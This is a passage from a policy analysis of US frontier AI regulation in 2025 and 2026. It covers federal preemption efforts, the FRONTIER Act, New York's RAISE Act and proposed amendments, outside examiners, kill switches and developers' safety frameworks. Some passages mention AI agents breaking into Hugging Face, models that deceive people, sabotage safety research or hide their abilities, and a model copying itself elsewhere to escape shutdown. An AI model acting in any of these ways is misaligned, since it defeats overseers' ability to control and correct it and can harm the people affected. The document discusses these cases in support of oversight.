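President Trump tried an executive order instead, signing it on 11 December 2025 while Hochul and the RAISE Act's sponsors were still negotiating. It directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also asked other agencies to consider withholding grants. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that "an executive order can't block states." He was right that a president cannot repeal a state law by order. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with a federal statute.

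Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Bores claimed that the sponsors had defeated the president's attempt to stop it. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also opposed the administration's efforts. Those efforts had stalled in the courts by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

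In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a bill that would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

### The House draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment. It would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed outside organizations to judge whether their mitigations were adequate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office also lists whistleblower protection,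 fines of up to $1 million a day and injunctions against violations, but no power to stop a model for being too dangerous.

The draft would have been stronger than New York's 2026 text in several ways. It included outside audits and whistleblower protection, which New York's legislature had dropped. It would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had yet been harmed. But it was weaker on timing, allowing 15 days to report an incident instead of New York's 72 hours. It also left out New York's registration requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

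That analysis concludes that the three-year bar would have affected the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois most. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave those laws alone, but the bar covered existing laws as well as new ones. Trahan's office has said the federal rules would replace the state laws. It is less clear whether the bar would have covered a law that limited a model's release, because it spared state rules on what happens at or after deployment, and a ban on release depends on tests that a developer runs before then.

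Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call (2026). The AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen also criticized the preemption clause, while two software trade associations supported the draft. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be a basis for productive talks.

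The objection to a federal ceiling is strongest if the federal rules turn out to be wrong. If a state discovered a new danger in the second year of a temporary bar, it could not regulate how companies build models, and Congress might not act in its place. Making the bar temporary limits that harm only if the technology changes slowly, and Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

### The FRONTIER Act

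Obernolte and Trahan divided their draft into 11 bills and introduced the part on catastrophic risk on 23 July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act. It would impose stricter duties on "large" developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Like New York's 2025 text, the bill could cover a company that spent heavily but earned little. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in a statement published by Obernolte's office that tying the duties to spending would spare startups "unnecessary federal red tape."

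The bill would also go further than New York in deciding what a good safety plan is. A new official in the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for frameworks. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers to assess whether their mitigations reached an acceptable level. The bill defines that level as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas New York's 2025 text left open whether benefits counted. An expert federal regulator would still have to estimate probabilities that nobody can measure well.

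Section 8 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." Verifiers who found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

Suppose the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March without warning because the danger left no time for it. The company would have until 11 March to request a hearing, where the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The order would lapse by 15 April unless the secretary issued a final one. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only on a new finding of danger. Before the final order, a court could hear only constitutional objections; after that, it could review the order itself. Violating either kind of order could cost $10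 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

This is a conduct rule, as New York's release ban was. New York's ban would have applied whether or not an official had noticed the danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could release a dangerous model until the secretary intervened, and the secretary could intervene only against an imminent catastrophe. But the secretary could stop a model during training, which New York could not have done under its ban. The federal definition of catastrophic risk also covers help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available, so it might include a cyberattack that people carried out with a model's help, which both New York texts leave out.

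States would have to give up regulating most of what New York's 2026 text covers. Section 9 would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. Unlike the June draft's bar, this one has no end date. A state could argue that duties already in force are not "new", but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the RAISE Act among the laws the clause targets.

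The three areas do not include a plain ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. Read literally, the bill would displace the disclosure duties that New York kept but might have spared the ban that it repealed. Developers would dispute this reading, because another clause protects state rules on the use and deployment of AI only if they put no substantive obligations on developers over a model's release. A court might also decide that a state ban interfered with the secretary's emergency power.

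The most serious objection to this exchange is that the federal power would protect people only if the secretary used it. The president appoints the secretary, and the bill would stop every other federal official from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. New York's attorney general, whom the state's voters elect, could have enforced the 2025 text whatever the administration thought. Federal law would offer more expertise and wider reach, but New Yorkers would no longer have the state's protection to fall back on if Washington failed to act.

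### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own bill among lawmakers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that the bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model.

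Outside evaluators would come from a registry kept by the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have to notify the department within 72 hours. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same three areas as in the FRONTIER Act.

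Going to a judge first would protect companies from a hasty or politically motivated order. Anthropic had reason to care about this, since federal export controls had stopped access to two of its models from 12 June until the end of that month. But it would also be slower, because a judge would need time to understand the evidence on a dangerous model, while under the FRONTIER Act the secretary could act first and face a challenge afterward. Anthropic wrote the draft and would have to obey the law, which is a reason to look closely at the draft's high threshold for action. Even so, it was proposing a direct limit on dangerous models, which New York's legislature had given up ten months earlier.

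The main federal measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Effect on state frontier laws | Power to stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Agencies challenge "onerous" laws and may withhold money | None |
| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year bar on laws about model development | None in the sponsors' summary |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | Bar on new duties in disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, with no end date | Secretary of commerce, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
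| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Overrides some laws in the same three areas | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, which weakened the case for preempting state laws without offering much in return. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor and let more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text. In September Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full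 House vote in December.

A floor would answer Carson's objection, but it would also take away much of what the industry wanted from a national law. Companies might still have to follow a stricter rule in New York or Illinois, and in practice the strictest state could set the standard for a model sold everywhere. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggested at the December panel that Congress match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to add their own, and companies would get something close to a single rule. But Congress would have to adopt the stricter duties that the industry has resisted in the states.

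The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risk with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have the power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. Trahan's House bill will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and she would then have to reintroduce it. New York's law takes effect the same month, and DIGIT could later accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting system in place of the state's.

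## The case for outside examiners and a state power to halt

Some supporters of disclosure think it is not enough on its own. They want outside experts to check what the companies disclose, and they want the state to be able to act when a check finds a problem. Under the 2026 text, New York will have an office to receive the companies' documents, a research center to study them and lawyers to sue over them. The act gives none of these bodies the right to examine an unreleased model or block its release.

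### What New York will have in January 2027

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is new and small. Hochul announced its first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the act takes effect (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Marc Gilman, the new deputy director, is a technology lawyer who ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Staff at the Department of Financial Services (DFS) had already begun work on the act, and the Jamestown radio station WRFA reported that more full-time staff would join DIGIT in the following weeks and months. Gilman's field is compliance, not machine learning, so the office's technical judgment will depend on those later hires.

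The state budget sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and a team to oversee compliance, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, an article on the Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua. The article adds that Hochul's administration had not announced the office's final size. Large developers will cover the office's costs "in pro rata shares", which the act does not define. If ten companies split $10.4 million equally, each would owe $1.04 million, slightly more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

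The registration portal opened on 10 November. A large developer has to set up access, confirm that the person filing may act for the company, and submit its disclosure statement. National Law Review advises companies to confirm which reporting period applies to their quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. This is sensible because the 30-day deadline in the DFS guidance, read literally, could make a summary for October to December 2026 due on 30 January 2027, even though the act was not in force that quarter.

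On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university. The Paypers reports that the center has $55 million in donations and capital and will work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. More than 80 New York scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private donors. Hochul said that "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word". Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* calls the effort the first state-run AI testing program in the country.

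The center can study only what companies disclose publicly, as Engadget points out. Its scientists can read a framework with the trade secrets removed, and they can test a released model as any customer could. They cannot test a model before its release or use a version with the company's filters switched off. If a released model refuses to help them with a pathogen, they learn that the refusals work against their questions, but not what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. A framework's thresholds are supposed to measure that ability. Models with published weights are an exception, because the scientists could retrain them not to refuse and then test them.

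DIGIT could share a little more with the center. Section 1422 lets the office share incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments with "other governmental entities", and a center at a state university might count as one. The section also requires DIGIT to limit access to the internal-use reports to authorized personnel, and even scientists with that authorization would be reading a company's summary of its own work.

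The attorney general's AI unit, which Letitia James announced a week after the portal opened, must similarly rely on published documents, tips from workers and subpoenas unless DIGIT chooses to forward incident reports.

### What DIGIT could add by rule

Part of this could change without a new law. Section 1429 of the New York State Senate's print authorizes DIGIT to adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. The section's three examples are information about what followed an incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to the office.

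Using this power, DIGIT could probably require companies to:

- send it their frameworks without redactions, which would restore some of the access that officials had under the 2025 text;
- explain the cause of an incident and the repair, since the 72-hour report needs only a short statement;
- report thefts of model weights that have not yet hurt anyone;
- submit test records detailed enough for the Binghamton scientists to repeat the tests.

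It could also define words that the act leaves open, such as "extensively" in the clause on internal use. The attorney general may seek fines when a large developer fails to transmit a document "required to be published or transmitted under this article", a phrase that probably covers documents required by rules adopted under the article.

DIGIT could not use the section to bring back the release ban, set a minimum level of protection or cap a company's computing power. None of these is a reporting or publication requirement, and New York's courts do not let agencies make major policy choices that belong to the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down indoor smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on its own. DIGIT would have a weaker case for restoring the release ban than the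 council had for its restrictions, because the legislature passed the ban and then repealed it. It is less clear whether DIGIT could require companies to hire outside auditors. It could perhaps make a company publish any outside assessment the company commissions, but ordering the company to commission one seems to go beyond reporting.

### Two bills from May 2026

The first version of the RAISE Act included an annual audit requirement, which the legislature dropped before voting. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* predicted that safety advocates would try to add one to the state laws already enacted. On 15 May 2026, less than two months after Hochul signed the amendment, Gounardes introduced a bill to do that and a companion bill on standards.

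The verification bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would make each large developer hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would report whether the company had followed its framework, where the framework was too vague to check, whether the redactions were lawful, and whether the company's statements about risk were consistent with the verifier's findings. The company would have to hand over unredacted documents, everything it had sent to DIGIT, and any other material the verifier reasonably needed. Officials could read the full report on request, and the public would get a summary.

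A verifier under this bill would check whether a company had kept its promises, without judging whether they were good enough. For example, a company whose framework promised only a warning in its terms of use could pass by including it there.

The companion bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), deals with that company. It would have DIGIT set minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028 "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and review them every year in light of new incidents and research. The bill reuses the word "unreasonable" from the 2025 text, but DIGIT would define it in advance after consulting developers, academics and others. That would answer much of the complaint that companies could not know what the old standard required. However, the first binding minimum would not come until more than two years after the bill's introduction.

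The legislature adjourned in the first week of June without passing either bill. The AI bills that did pass covered uses such as companion chatbots and surveillance pricing, and MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes a shift away from regulating developers. In July, Smith Moses' bill tracker page, *Require Outside AI Audits*, still listed the verification bill in a Senate committee and gave it a 31 percent chance of passing.

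### What RAISE Act 2.0 would do

Gounardes tried again at the end of October with a much broader bill, S10731, which he called RAISE Act 2.0. His Assembly partner this time was Jordan Wright. Gounardes argued in his statement that "we can't trust Big Tech companies to regulate themselves", and the sponsors cited recent incidents involving AI systems. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) has the fullest description of the bill.

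The bill would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years. This threshold is meant to catch well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion, spent $1.2 billion and earned nothing would be fully covered, whereas under the 2026 text it would have only the basic duties.

Every quarter, a covered company would have to report how much of its AI research it had automated and whether it was using its models to speed up the development of later ones. If a model's risk or its ability to automate research rose significantly, the company would have to report it within 72 hours, even if no accident had occurred. For example, if internal tests showed that a new model could suddenly do a month of a researcher's work, the company would presumably have to tell the state.

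Independent "frontier examiners", licensed by the state, would evaluate the companies' safety practices and risk assessments, a wider task than checking compliance with a framework. According to PYMNTS, a news site on payments and technology, the outside audits would be annual, and a senior officer would have to certify the company's filings. Certifying the filings gives the officer a personal reason to check whether reassuring claims in them are true. DFS already makes banks and insurers certify each year that they comply with its cybersecurity rules.

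Two parts of the bill would let the state do more than collect information. DIGIT could limit the computing resources a developer uses for training and for automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, and the court's order could restrict a model's deployment in New York.

The case for limiting computing power is that automated research depends on it. Many copies of a model can do research at once, each writing code or running experiments, and the number of copies depends on the computers available. If a company has enough computers for 10,000 copies and the state allows it 2,000, the work should slow, perhaps to a fifth of its former pace, giving the company's safety staff time to study the results.

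Such a limit would be hard to enforce. The same chips can train a model, serve customers and run automated research, so DIGIT would need to know what each computing job was for. The quarterly reports and the examiners could supply some of that information. DIGIT, with a budget of $10.4 million, would still have to choose a specific limit and defend it against companies that spend billions.

### Which powers would return

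The table compares the new bill, as Fox-Sowell and PYMNTS describe it, with the two versions of the act.

| Power | 2025 text | 2026 text | RAISE Act 2.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order against a dangerous model | Attorney general could seek an injunction | No clause | Attorney general could seek orders halting dangerous activities, including deployment in New York | Restored |
| Limit on release before any official acts | Ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk | None | Limits come from a court or from DIGIT | Not restored on this description |
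| Full coverage of developers with little revenue | More than $100 million spent on computing | No | More than $1 billion spent on development over three years | Partly restored |
| Reports before anyone is hurt | Listed events showing increased risk | Mainly deception by a model | Significant rises in risk or in ability to automate research | Restored and widened |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day, then $3 million a day | Restored and widened for long violations |
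| Outside checks | None | None required | Annual, by licensed examiners | New |
| Reports on automated research | None | None, though companies summarize risks from internal use | Quarterly | New |
| Limits on computing power | None | None | DIGIT could impose them | New |

The daily fines would exceed the 2025 maximums after ten days, for both first and repeat violations. PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million. A short violation would cost less than under the 2025 text, so a company that published one false statement and withdrew it the next day would have little to fear. Daily fines are better suited to the violations that the 2025 text handled worst, such as keeping a dangerous model on sale for months, because the fine grows each day.

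The higher spending test would leave out some companies that the legislature meant to cover in 2025. A developer that had spent $300 million on computing for frontier models and had few customers would have counted as a large developer then, but it would not have the main duties in either the 2026 text or the new bill.

Without the ban, the state would have to act first, as the federal government would under the FRONTIER Act. The attorney general would have to learn of the danger and persuade a judge, but she would probably know far more than under the 2025 text. A ban without supervision might well prevent about as many bad releases as a power to halt with supervision, and the legislature would get more from having both.

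### Illinois's audit

Illinois has already enacted a law, SB 315, that requires independent audits of whether companies comply with their safety obligations. Like New York's law, it takes effect at the start of 2027, and its main requirements are otherwise similar, according to The Paypers. A developer active in both states will therefore need an auditor for Illinois, while New York requires it only to describe how it uses third parties.

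That weakens one argument against an audit in New York. A company that already pays for an Illinois audit could give New York the same report, if New York's rules accepted it. But the Illinois audit, like Gounardes's verification bill, concerns compliance. The RAISE Act 2.0 examiners would also evaluate the company's risk assessment, which takes more skill and leaves more room for disagreement.

### Encode AI and the governor's "kill switch"

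Encode AI, an organization that campaigns for AI safety laws, supports the new bill. Its director of state policy, Ben Snyder, told Fox-Sowell that much of what regulators and the public know about AI risks comes from voluntary disclosures or from employees who speak up, sometimes damaging their careers. The RAISE Act will make some of those disclosures compulsory from January, but the companies will still be describing their own work. Snyder wants examiners with the same technical background as the companies' researchers, so that companies cannot run "circles around them".

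Snyder's best evidence is the investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He said outside researchers got limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. A legal right of access would help because the company could decide how much the reviewers saw and for how long. The investigation also shows that at least a few capable reviewers exist.

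Snyder also argues that competition has pushed development ahead of the science of making models safe, and that automated research could widen the gap. The limits on computing power rest on this argument. It would favor a national limit over a state one, because a company slowed by New York would lose ground to a rival that avoided the state. Snyder also cites the lack of a federal policy as a reason for states to act.

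Hochul had moved in the same direction a month before the bill appeared, when she introduced Gilman in September and said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, defines the term as a way for companies or the government to turn off a model in an emergency, and calls the remark "a significant about-face" for a governor who had weakened the act the year before. The 2026 text requires companies to describe how they handle catastrophic risk and then to do what they described. It does not require them to warn about unsafe models in their safety plans, which Edwards writes is all they now need to do.

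A kill switch could mean a technical ability or a legal power. In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed in July that developers "maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" their systems. RAISE Act 2.0 would let the state order a halt, but the order would have little effect if the company could not carry it out. A working kill switch would require both, along with a rule on who decides and how fast.

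Neither would stop a model whose weights are already on other people's computers. The switch works best for a model that runs only in the developer's data centers, which the developer can normally turn off already. The hard cases are a developer that does not want to turn the model off, a developer that notices the problem too late, and a model that has copied itself elsewhere. Only the first is clearly a problem that a court order solves.

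WRFA reported only that Hochul would spend the coming months exploring ways to build on the RAISE Act. She did not propose a law in September.

### Objections to examiners

The simplest objection is that nobody is ready to do the job. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois statute, which requires an audit, "describes a profession that does not exist". An accountant can check a company's books against standards refined over generations. An examiner of frontier models would need skills in biology, computer security and machine learning, and would have no agreed standard to apply. Most people with those skills can earn more at the companies they would be examining.

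Gounardes's verification bill has a reasonable answer to this. Until 2029 a developer could choose any verifier, provided neither had a financial stake in the other. DIGIT would write accreditation rules by July 2028, and only accredited verifiers could do the work from 2029. This would give a profession time to form before the state began to license it. New York would also need only perhaps a dozen good teams, since Bores once estimated that his original bill would cover fewer than ten companies, or slightly more. But the early audits would come from whoever was available, and a weak audit can be worse than none if officials trust it.

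Independence is harder in a small market, because an examiner with three possible clients cannot easily risk losing one. Accounting has had this problem even with far more clients. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning even more from it as a consultant, and missed or tolerated the fraud that destroyed both firms. The verification bill forbids a developer to make payment depend on the results, but the developer could still hire a more lenient examiner the next year. The ban on financial stakes would not clearly cover consulting contracts, though DIGIT could address those in the accreditation rules. The bill also lets the office temporarily bar verifiers' employees from taking jobs at developers.

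The state could go further by assigning the examiner itself and charging the developer, as it already plans to do for DIGIT's own costs. The developer would still pay but could not choose its examiner. DFS supervises banks in much this way, sending its own examiners and recovering the expense from the industry. For frontier models this seems better than licensing alone, provided the state can find people to do the work.

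Cost was the main complaint in 2025. In a letter about the first RAISE bill, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a group of organizations warned that annual audits and testing before release would place "unworkable burdens" on developers. RAISE Act 2.0 would reach only very large spenders. Suppose an examination cost $10 million a year, an invented and probably high figure. Costs would rise by 3 percent for a company that had spent $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year, and by 0.3 percent for a company spending ten times as much. These sums are not trivial for the smallest covered developers, but are far from unworkable.

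Security is the more difficult problem, because a thief or foreign government could target any examiner with access to unreleased models and unredacted plans. The verification bill would require DIGIT to write rules protecting trade secrets and cybersecurity, and would exempt the verifiers' reports from the state's freedom-of-information law. Examiners could also work on the company's premises and take nothing away. These conditions would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, and a careful legislature would weigh the remaining risk against the chance that a company overlooks a danger in its own model.

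### Objections to a power to halt

The Reason Foundation's complaint about the attorney general's discretion under the 2025 text applies more strongly to DIGIT's power over computing. The attorney general would have had to go to court, but under the new bill, as Fox-Sowell describes it, DIGIT could limit computing resources itself. The test, "when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks," is also loose, because a smaller training run will nearly always reduce the risk a little. The legislature could address these objections by adding a hearing, a time limit and a right of appeal, as the federal FRONTIER Act does for the secretary of commerce's orders.

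The bill would also risk a lawsuit from the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* lists interstate commerce and the First Amendment as the task force's grounds. Spangler reports that a White House official responded to Hochul's September remarks by objecting that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy".

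The state's position on interstate commerce is strong for some powers and weak for others. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. An order against deploying a model in New York resembles that law, since it limits what a company may sell in the state. But an order cutting the computing power of a data center in Texas would regulate conduct in Texas, and New York's claim to do so would rest on the model's also operating in New York. The power to issue such an order is the part of the bill most likely to fail in court.

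The First Amendment argument would probably target the reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content. Reports on a model's dangers are more factual than reports about hate speech and misinformation, and companies would file some of them confidentially, so New York would have a better case than California did. A challenge on these grounds would also threaten the 2026 text, which already compels companies to describe and publish their views of risk.

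Congress could end part of the argument sooner than the courts, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar the new auditing duties that New York's examiners would depend on.

### Where the bill stands

RAISE Act 2.0 was still a proposal in December 2026. Gounardes and Wright introduced it almost five months after the legislature's regular session ended, so they could not have expected a vote that year. Bills in New York expire with the two-year session at the end of December, so the sponsors of RAISE Act 2.0 and of the May bills on verification and minimum standards will have to reintroduce them under new numbers after the legislature meets on 6 January 2027.

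Even if both houses passed a new bill as soon as June 2027, the governor could wait until December to act and could again ask for changes first. By then DIGIT would have received its first quarterly summaries, and Illinois would have had nearly a year to find out whether anyone could do the audits.

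## Whether a duty to follow one's own safety plan limits conduct

Defenders of the 2026 text can argue that it does more than make companies publish documents. Section 1427 of S8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the attorney general sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The company writes the rules, but the state can punish it for conduct that breaks them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments.

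Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told Cybersecurity Law Report that the 2025 text's duties to install safeguards and hold back unsafe models were "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. A duty to follow one's own safety plan falls somewhere between the two. How much it limits a company depends on what the company must commit to and how easily it can withdraw those commitments.

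### How little a framework can promise

A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles ten matters, including mitigations, but a detailed procedure can still leave the company free to choose almost any outcome. For example, a framework might say that when a model crosses the company's threshold for hacking ability, three named executives will meet within ten days, read the test report, consider six listed mitigations and record their reasons. They may then approve the release with any or none of the six. The attorney general could sue if the executives never met, but not over their decision to release the model without any of the mitigations.

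Atleson doubts that the words "in detail" matter and thinks a framework might look the same without them. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine says companies also have freedom because the definition of catastrophic risk covers only "foreseeable" and "material" risks. In his view, companies can leave out risks that they plausibly judge to be neither.

Specific promises also create legal risk. A company that writes "a person reviews every alert within an hour" will break its framework the first night it gets too many alerts, while one that writes "we review alerts in proportion to their seriousness" will almost never break it. Most lawyers would recommend the vaguer wording, and a long description of how staff rank the alerts would probably satisfy the demand for detail.

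Some companies will make exact promises anyway, to reassure customers or because they already do what they describe. A manager at such a company who is late with a release cannot legally skip a promised test unless the company first changes its framework. That usually involves lawyers and senior executives, who may refuse.

### Taking a promise back

The company can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification, so "our competitors do not do this" would count as one.

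It is less clear whether a company can act on a change to its framework before publishing it. Section 1421 requires a developer to comply with a framework that it also publishes, so the attorney general could argue that the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it. The company would reply that the 30 days for publishing run from when it "makes" a modification, which suggests that a change can take effect before it is published. The company's reading seems slightly more natural, though no court has considered either.

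Two other duties give a company less room to delay publishing a change when it is releasing a model. If it dropped a mitigation the day before release, the transparency report due by release day would have to mention the change or risk misleading readers who had seen only the old framework. Leaving the old version on its website as if it were current might also be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so a careful company would publish the change at once. No such report is due when a company starts using a model internally, so there it could take the full 30 days to publish the change.

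A developer can also use its framework to make its own promises harder to withdraw. If the framework required board approval for every change and said that changes took effect only on publication, a change made any other way would violate it. But the company could later remove these requirements by publishing a change that the board had approved.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shows how a developer may revise a burdensome promise. The first version appeared in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI. The first version set capability levels and the protections each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time.

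Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

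The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still says Anthropic would delay a model in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

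Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many readers believed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that its model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger expensive protections or a pause. Developers have the same incentive under New York's law, because they run the assessments that determine which of their promises apply.

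If version 3.0 were Anthropic's legal framework in New York, the attorney general could enforce some parts of it, such as the commitment to keep protections against help with chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as the current ones. She could also enforce the commitments to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to commission a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic has followed its own main procedures. The attorney general would have much more trouble enforcing the parts that concern expensive new safety work, such as the planned "eyes on everything" system, which would collect logs of all critical AI development work inside the company and use AI to search them for signs of misbehavior by people or models. That plan is among the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the policy describes as public goals and "not hard commitments".

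Shortly before SB 53 took effect, however, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that law "and other regulatory requirements", and said the RSP would remain voluntary. It also argued that SB 53 would prevent companies from abandoning their safety commitments "quietly" as models improved or competition grew. Less than two months later, it openly gave up the RSP's pause pledge because of competition. By its own account of the two documents, SB 53 did not govern the RSP.

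Other developers could use the same arrangement in New York, keeping a modest framework that the state enforces and a more ambitious voluntary policy that the state does not enforce. The act's rule on false statements would still apply to the voluntary policy, because the rule covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company could not claim to follow the voluntary policy while ignoring it, but it could abandon the policy at any time if it said so.

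### The first allegation under SB 53

California's law also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. About five weeks after that duty took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it, which OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, called for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

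OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which now backs RAISE Act 2.0, said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a weaker predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks without help.

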